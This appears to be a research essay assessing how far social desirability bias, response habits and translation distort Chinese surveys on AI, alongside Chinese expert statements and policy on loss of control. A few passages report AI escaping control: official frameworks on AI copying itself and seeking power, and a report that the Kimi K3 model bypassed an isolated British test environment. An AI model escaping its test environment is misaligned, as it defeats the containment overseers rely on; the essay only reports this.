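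Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, ran a much larger list experiment, with more than 12,000 participants, which reduced the margin of error to 5 points. But the direct question came from a different survey a year earlier, so part of the 14-point gap may have other causes.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found overstatement of 16 to 22 points online, and Truex gives about 25 points for the later version of the study. Robinson and Tannenberg found overstatement most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, many of whom are likely to join online panels. But Li and colleagues find that studies disagree about who hides their views, especially on age and Party membership, so it is hard to say whether students or AI researchers would be more or less candid than other people.

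Tests that measure how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words haven't settled the dispute. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used such a test and found automatic trust in the government, but it was unrelated to the trust people reported. Carter and colleagues reply that quick positive associations may reflect fear that people have absorbed. Truex thinks surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party but that support is still broad. That seems the most reasonable reading of such varied results.

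### How far this carries over to AI

Complaining to a pollster about chatbots is much less sensitive than criticising Xi Jinping. In Nicholson and Huang's study, the overstatement was smaller for less sensitive subjects, falling from 23 points for the term limit to 14 for the central government and 5 for local government. If opinions about AI products are no more sensitive than those about local government, pressure might add 5 points or fewer to the Chinese scores.

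But Carter and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their largest gap was on the system of government, which they considered less sensitive than Xi's leadership. They attribute this to people staying cautious about Xi even in the list experiment. If they are right, a small gap can mean that respondents are very afraid as well as that they are honest, and one can't confidently predict the gap for AI from how sensitive the subject seems.

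When asked directly, large majorities of Chinese respondents have reported worries about AI's effects on privacy and the value of their skills, and about bad outcomes in general. That would be surprising if most of them thought it was dangerous to voice any criticism of AI.

AI is also a national priority, though, and it is safer to praise a national priority than to call it a mistake. Regulating AI is official policy too, so pressure to agree with official policy could have helped produce the combination of optimism and support for regulation that Corvino and Li found distinctive in Chinese students.

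A pollster could separate support for AI regulation from deference to the government by asking half the sample whether the state should regulate something ordinary, such as lifts or electric scooters. If 85 percent said yes to that too, the 85 percent of students who supported regulating AI would reveal little about their views on AI. Asking whether current rules are too weak would be more informative, because agreeing would imply criticism of the government.

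A pause in AI development isn't official policy, so respondents who wanted to please the authorities had little reason to support one. Pressure is therefore unlikely to explain why about a third of respondents supported a pause in both the 2023 CLAI survey and the student survey.

Students could have found official support for either answer on extinction, so pressure could have pushed their answers in either direction. If they hid their worry as much as Carter and colleagues' respondents hid their opposition, by 28.5 points on average, the true share who think AI could threaten humanity would be about 46 percent rather than 17 percent. That is slightly above the 44 percent of Americans who told YouGov that extinction was likely. If the students were instead repeating official warnings, the true share would be below 17 percent. The comparison on extinction therefore depends on an untested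 assumption about how candid the students were.

A list experiment on extinction would need a large sample and a way to detect careless answers. With the 1,028 students in Corvino and Li's survey, the margin of error would be about 12 points, and reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 17,000 respondents. Careless answers would also make it look as if people were hiding their worry. If 17 percent of people really believed that AI could threaten humanity and a fifth of the sample answered at random, the list estimate would be about 24 percent, even if nobody had concealed anything. A harmless opinion that is equally uncommon would make a good placebo for detecting this error.

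### Subtracting the largest overstatement

The net-benefit figures that David Sacks cited were 83 percent for China and 39 percent for the United States. Subtracting the largest published overstatement, about 35 points, gives

83 − 35 = 48

which is still 9 points above the American figure. The table repeats the calculation for other polls, and also for two smaller overstatements: the 14-point average across authoritarian countries and the 28.5-point average that Carter and colleagues found in China. Each entry is China's remaining lead over the United States, in points.

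| Item | As published | Minus 14 | Minus 28.5 | Minus 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More benefit than harm (cited by Sacks) | 44 | 30 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Trust in AI (Edelman) | 55 | 41 | 26.5 | 20 |
| Excitement about AI products (Ipsos, 2026) | 50 | 36 | 21.5 | 15 |
| Enthusiasm about growing use (Edelman) | 37 | 23 | 8.5 | 2 |

China still leads on every item, but its 2-point lead on enthusiasm could be due to chance. The 69 percent in the unidentified survey that Xinhua cited would fall to 34 percent, below the American 39 percent.

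For concealment to explain the whole gap in the figures Sacks cited, more than half of the people who gave a favourable answer (44 of the 83 percent) would have to be hiding a different view. Carter and colleagues' largest estimate implies that about two-fifths of the people who praised China's political system did so insincerely, so a higher share would be remarkable on a question about whether AI is useful.

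This is only a rough bound. Opinions about AI are probably less sensitive than opinions about the political system, so 35 points is probably too high. Flaws in list experiments may also have inflated the estimate. But if respondents stayed cautious even in the list experiment, 35 points understates how much they hide, and the figure for AI may not be smaller. The calculation also assumes that Americans answer honestly.

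Subtracting a fixed number of points is also an assumption. If removing concealment instead cuts favourable answers by a fixed proportion, a fall of 35 points from 87 percent is a cut of two-fifths. China's net-benefit score would then be about 50 percent, which makes little difference. But enthusiasm would fall from 54 percent to 32 rather than 19, and China's lead would be 15 points rather than 2.

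Poor coverage would add to the problem. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a panel represents 60 percent of Chinese adults, and that only 48 percent of those sincerely see more benefit than harm. About 26 percent of the adults the panel misses would have to share that view to keep the national figure above 39 percent. That seems likely, but the result is much less secure than the published 44-point gap suggests.

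### Habits of agreeing and choosing the middle

A *response style* is a habit of answering a certain way regardless of what the question says. Unlike falsification, it doesn't involve hiding anything. A habit of agreeing may have inflated both the hopeful and the alarming results in CLAI's 2021 survey, and it would also raise China's scores on Ipsos's favourable statements.

Edelman's results give some idea of how large this habit might be. Edelman asked about thirteen changes that might increase enthusiasm for generative AI, and the median share saying yes was 15 points higher in China than in the United States. If habit explained all of that difference, subtracting it would still leave a 35-point gap in excitement about AI products. Some of the 15-point difference is probably real enthusiasm, so it is more likely to overestimate the habit than to underestimate it.

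The student survey allows a stricter check for habitual agreement. Students who agree with every statement would not have disagreed that AI might threaten humanity, so they made up at most 17 percent of the sample. If all 17 percent were agreeing by habit, 76 percent of the other students still expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 80 percent of the full sample.

Choosing the midpoint of a rating scale makes both hope and fear look weaker. In 1995 the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in Taiwan and Japan chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada, though the differences were small. The study is old and didn't include mainland China. If the habit exists there too, Edelman's trust figure for China may be too low, since Edelman counted only answers above the midpoint as trust. The Tsinghua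 security survey's average of 2.86 out of 5 for uncontrolled AI would also be closer to the middle than people's real views.

People who give a neutral answer may sometimes be hiding a definite opinion. When Nicholson and Huang asked directly about the term limit, 464 people chose the neutral option. In the list experiment, only 44 percent of this group supported removing the limit, so the researchers concluded that most were quietly opposed, though the margin of error was about 26 points. About a fifth of the students gave a neutral or unsure answer on extinction and on a pause. Some of them may also have been hiding a view, but it isn't obvious which view they would hide on these subjects.

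### Correcting for how people use a scale

*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of fictional people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Suppose a pollster describes Mr Zhao, who reads about AI disasters every evening and sometimes can't sleep afterwards, and asks how worried he is on a scale from 1 to 5. A woman in Chengdu rates him 3 and herself 3. A man in Ohio rates him 5 and himself 4. The man's self-rating is higher, but he considers himself less worried than Mr Zhao, while the woman considers herself equally worried, so after correction she is the more worried of the two.

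Gary King and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2004 with a comparison of China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs. The order reversed when the researchers adjusted for how people in each country had rated the same fictional citizens. A published comparison can therefore rank two countries in the wrong order.

The method works only if people in both countries understand the description the same way and rate Mr Zhao by the standard they use for themselves. It can't correct for fear, because a cautious respondent may rate Mr Zhao honestly and then lie about herself. None of the AI polls described here is known to have used vignettes. CLAI could have taken the simpler precaution of reversing the statement for half the sample, but this deals only with people's habit of agreeing with whatever statement they are given.

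### When a translation changes the question

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to harm from the system itself, and "AI security" to attacks, theft or leaks. A Chinese question about *anquan* may cover both, so a respondent worried about criminals stealing his bank details could be counted as worried about AI safety. A reader of the English translation might mistake his answer for fear of losing control of AI.

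Translation may affect the students' answers about cooperation with the United States. "Developed safely" would most naturally be translated with *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. A student might then disagree that AI will be safe without cooperation because she fears cyberattacks between the two countries, even if she hasn't considered whether an AI system could escape human control.

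Corvino and Li also translated "transformative AI" as *qianyan rengong zhineng* (前沿人工智能), or "frontier AI", because the phrase is more common in Chinese and, in their view, has a similar meaning. But transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, whereas frontier AI is whatever is most advanced at the time. In April 2024 that meant chatbots that students could already use, which had not changed society that deeply. A student could reasonably think that those chatbots were harmless and that transformative AI would be dangerous. Her answer to the Chinese question would reflect only her view of the chatbots. The researchers tried to word each question so that a person would answer it the same way in either language. They could have tested this by randomly giving bilingual students one version or the other.

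Even within one language, wording can affect answers as much as fear does. In a face-to-face survey, Li and colleagues found that 37.8 percent of people rated their trust in county or district *officials* at 6 or more out of 10. In Nicholson and Huang's online survey, 72.3 percent said they trusted their municipal or county *government*. Both surveys asked directly, yet the figures differ by about 35 points, as much as the largest overstatement in any of the list experiments. The choice between "officials" and "government" explains only part of this gap, because the samples, years and scales also differed.

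### Which AI findings are most exposed

Findings about the government are the most exposed to political pressure. Trust in the state to control AI, which might explain some of the public's calm, resembles the answers that the list experiments give reason to doubt. Support for regulation is almost as exposed. The extinction comparison is also weak, because it is unclear whether any pressure would raise or lower the concern people report.

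It is much safer to conclude that China leads the United States on net benefit and trust than to say by how much. Rankings made by the same respondents are also fairly robust, because a habit of agreeing or choosing the middle option affects every item similarly. Uncontrolled AI's 13th place among 17 security threats is therefore more reliable than its average score.

The worries about uncontrollable AI that people described in their own words for CLAI in 2021 are even less exposed to translation problems, because their answers didn't depend on a Chinese translation of an American idea.

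## Interviews, public statements and policy as a check on the surveys

The latest surveys of AI researchers in China are from 2023, and pollsters have rarely asked the Chinese public directly about an AI catastrophe. Interviews, speeches and government documents are more recent, but they can't show how common a view is. They suggest that some senior Chinese scientists and officials take loss of control over AI seriously, and that the state plans for it while prioritizing growth.

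### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, until progress no longer depends on people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and asked 25 of them about it in August and September 2025. The sample wasn't random, because they found seven through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

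Twenty of Field and colleagues' 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But participants who knew Chinese research circles said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. Field and colleagues quote only one of these participants, a professor at a university in China, and don't say how many there were. They call their international comparisons speculative.

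The professor's claim about research circles rests partly on writing about the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, where people thought an explosion was impossible or years away. Most Weibo users are not AI researchers, and thinking an explosion is years away is very different from thinking it is impossible. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. The study can't check this outsider's impression against views from inside those companies, because its group of leading AI companies included only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

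The professor is the only person quoted describing Chinese scepticism, but doesn't seem to share it. In the same interview, the professor expected companies to try to remove humans from AI research once humans became the bottleneck, and feared that self-improving AI would make researchers irrelevant.

The doubts are not clearly specific to China, and the apparent national difference may be mostly one between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Participants described similar attitudes in Germany and the United Kingdom, and academics were generally more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

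The interviewees' scepticism about an intelligence explosion can be consistent with AI Impacts' finding that researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than others do. A researcher could expect two decades of steady progress to produce machines that can do every job by 2045, without an explosion. She could also fear losing control of them, since a system doesn't have to improve itself to evade the people running it. Scepticism about an explosion is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers dismiss loss of control.

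### Three scientists on losing control

Prominent Chinese scientists have discussed the danger more directly. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article based mostly on Chinese-language sources, covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo.

Huang chairs BAAI, the Beijing research institute that helped CLAI recruit its honoured experts. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevents machines from surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. He signed the pause letter in 2023. By mid-2025 he favoured faster work on defences, saying that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted this would happen.

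His forecasts for human-level AI have stayed close to 2045, nearly the same as the 2044 median among China-educated researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. He argues that safety should advance as fast as capability and has often said that safety work lags behind. Logogram considers his laboratory's testing of AI systems for dangerous capabilities some of the best in China, so his concern has had practical results. BAAI, by contrast, has produced little safety research despite Huang's warnings.

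Zhang is a Tsinghua professor who helped found the field in China. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots' intelligence approached their own, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and the present danger he worried about was deepfake fraud. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He has separately said that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted.

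Zhang uses "control" in two senses, and respondents to the 2021 CLAI survey may have too. Those who described the risks of strong AI in their own words most often mentioned uncontrollability. Because the question concerned strong AI, many probably meant machines that escape or overpower people. But some may have meant only that engineers can't predict what a neural network will do, which is a much milder worry.

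The three scientists who give these warnings also have high hopes for AI. Huang has described the mission of human-level AI as guarding and expanding human civilisation. Similarly, at least 45 percent of CLAI's respondents in 2021 saw an existential risk in strong AI but still wanted people to develop it.

### Who speaks, and within what limits

Logogram chose these scientists partly because they are among the most vocal in China on safety, so their statements don't show what their colleagues think. If China had 500 senior AI scientists (an invented number) and only one in ten feared losing control of AI, 50 people could still give speeches about it, far more than most lists of quotations include. MIRI's memo is even more selective, because it was written to collect signs that China wants to cooperate.

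Politics further limits which views are expressed, because prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines in public. Some also repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. Scientists have their own motives too. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, and others may enjoy being seen as part of a far-sighted global elite.

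These statements still carry some information. Experts can speak quite freely on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled its position. Most of the speeches and articles that Logogram cites were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and weren't publicized abroad, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. Huang's 2015 article came nine years before the first Chinese AI safety framework to describe loss of control, so he was probably not repeating an official line. His support for a pause went beyond government policy.

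At a large AI conference in Shanghai in 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), said that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech at length in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Yao's speech suggests that pollsters who drop questions about extinction out of caution may be overestimating how sensitive the subject is, although a celebrated professor has more protection than a polling company.

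### Whether public opinion moves policy

Even a perfect survey of the Chinese public would predict policy only if officials responded to public opinion. Research suggests that they respond mainly to threats of trouble. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu describe an experiment in which they sent online requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied. Replies were considerably more common when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but not when the writer claimed to be a loyal Party member.

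Requests to county offices are very different from national AI policy, and nobody appears to have run a similar study on AI. If the same incentives apply, officials should respond most to worries that could lead to protests. A driver who loses his living to robotaxis is probably more likely to protest than a student who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. In January 2026 the state news agency reported that the government would soon release a plan for AI's effect on employment, according to The Star. But a government that watches unemployment closely might have planned this without public pressure.

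The state also influences public opinion. Officials promote AI as a source of economic growth and censors remove some posts about its failures, so policy may produce part of the optimism that pollsters measure. Public enthusiasm would then match a policy of rapid deployment even if officials never looked at a poll.

Experts can influence policy more directly than the public can. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior leaders. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state newspaper, reports that research organisations and leading companies helped the government draft its 2025 safety framework. Surveys of researchers and developers are therefore probably a better guide to Chinese AI policy than surveys of the public, despite their smaller and less representative samples.

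### Official concern alongside public optimism

General optimism about AI in China is well documented. The Star also reports that, in the KPMG study, 69 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This is probably the survey that Xinhua cited without naming. If such optimism meant dismissing AI's gravest dangers, and policy reflected public opinion, official texts should contain little about catastrophe.

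The Chinese government has repeatedly acknowledged catastrophic risk from AI since 2023. In November 2023, at a summit in England, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States signed too, so the signature doesn't show that China was more worried than the other signatories.

In February 2025, experts with government support launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside a summit in Paris. (MIRI dates the launch to June 2025, the month Singer and colleagues published their paper on the association.) CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up. A document from the launch calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

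Chinese documents have described loss of control over AI in growing detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework said that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. A second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

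In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for vigilance over models that escape isolated test environments and attack outside systems. In August a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had bypassed an isolated British test environment.

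Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech also seems to mark a change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January he discussed future technologies in general. She adds that it isn't clear that he means by "loss of control" what AI safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology.

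Between 2022 and 2025, Chinese respondents became more likely to agree with Ipsos's statement that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Over the same period, official descriptions of the risk of losing control of AI became more explicit.

### Growth and deployment first

A government can easily name a danger, and China has committed itself far more firmly to spreading AI than to preventing loss of control. Its AI+ plan, announced in August 2025, aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policies on loss of control described above have no comparable numerical targets.

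When Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. Its main job was to represent China abroad. They think the government backed it largely to take part in international discussions, although the experts behind it seem genuinely worried. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

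Much official safety work concerns more ordinary harms. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities are building a test for AI models that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern over loss of control in the 2025 framework, but also the Party's constant focus on the content of information. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

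Xi (2026) makes four proposals in *Full text*. The first is about innovation and the second is about keeping AI under human control. He compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The order of the proposals doesn't prove much by itself, but it is consistent with the spending and the targets.

The clearest counter-evidence came in September 2026, after Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that state newspapers accused the Americans of trying to preserve their country's dominance, and that a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering". The newspapers objected mainly to a slowdown designed without China. One of them, the Global Times, accepted that the danger exists but rejected the American proposal, arguing that excluding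 China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

### Where these sources match the surveys

The official position resembles what many survey respondents have said. CNA describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as a powerful technology whose risks can be contained by standards and state oversight. Most students and developers supported regulation, and trust in the state may explain some of the public's calm. The Tsinghua security survey also fits this position, since about three in ten respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high threat but ranked it below most other dangers. The Standard quotes Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

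The surveys and state policy conflict most over a pause. About a third of respondents in both the 2023 CLAI survey and the 2024 student survey supported one, but the state has shown no interest in slowing its own developers. The hostile editorials may also affect future surveys. A student who has read that calls for a slowdown are a "Cold War playbook" might hesitate to tell a stranger that she supports one. If support fell in a new survey, some of the drop could be due to caution rather than a change of mind.

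The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because the same small network produced much of the survey evidence of concern and some of the policy evidence that seems to confirm it. Yi Zeng led both CLAI surveys and helped build CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced CnAISDA in Paris and heads the Tsinghua centre that ran the security survey. Huang helped CLAI find respondents. Boshen Li, who co-wrote the student survey, had interned at Tse's organisation. Singer and colleagues describe the experts behind CnAISDA as holding a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

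Researchers' stake in AI safety doesn't make their survey results wrong, and people who worry about a danger are the most likely to ask others about it. But a survey by researchers without that stake would be a stronger check on the results than another speech.
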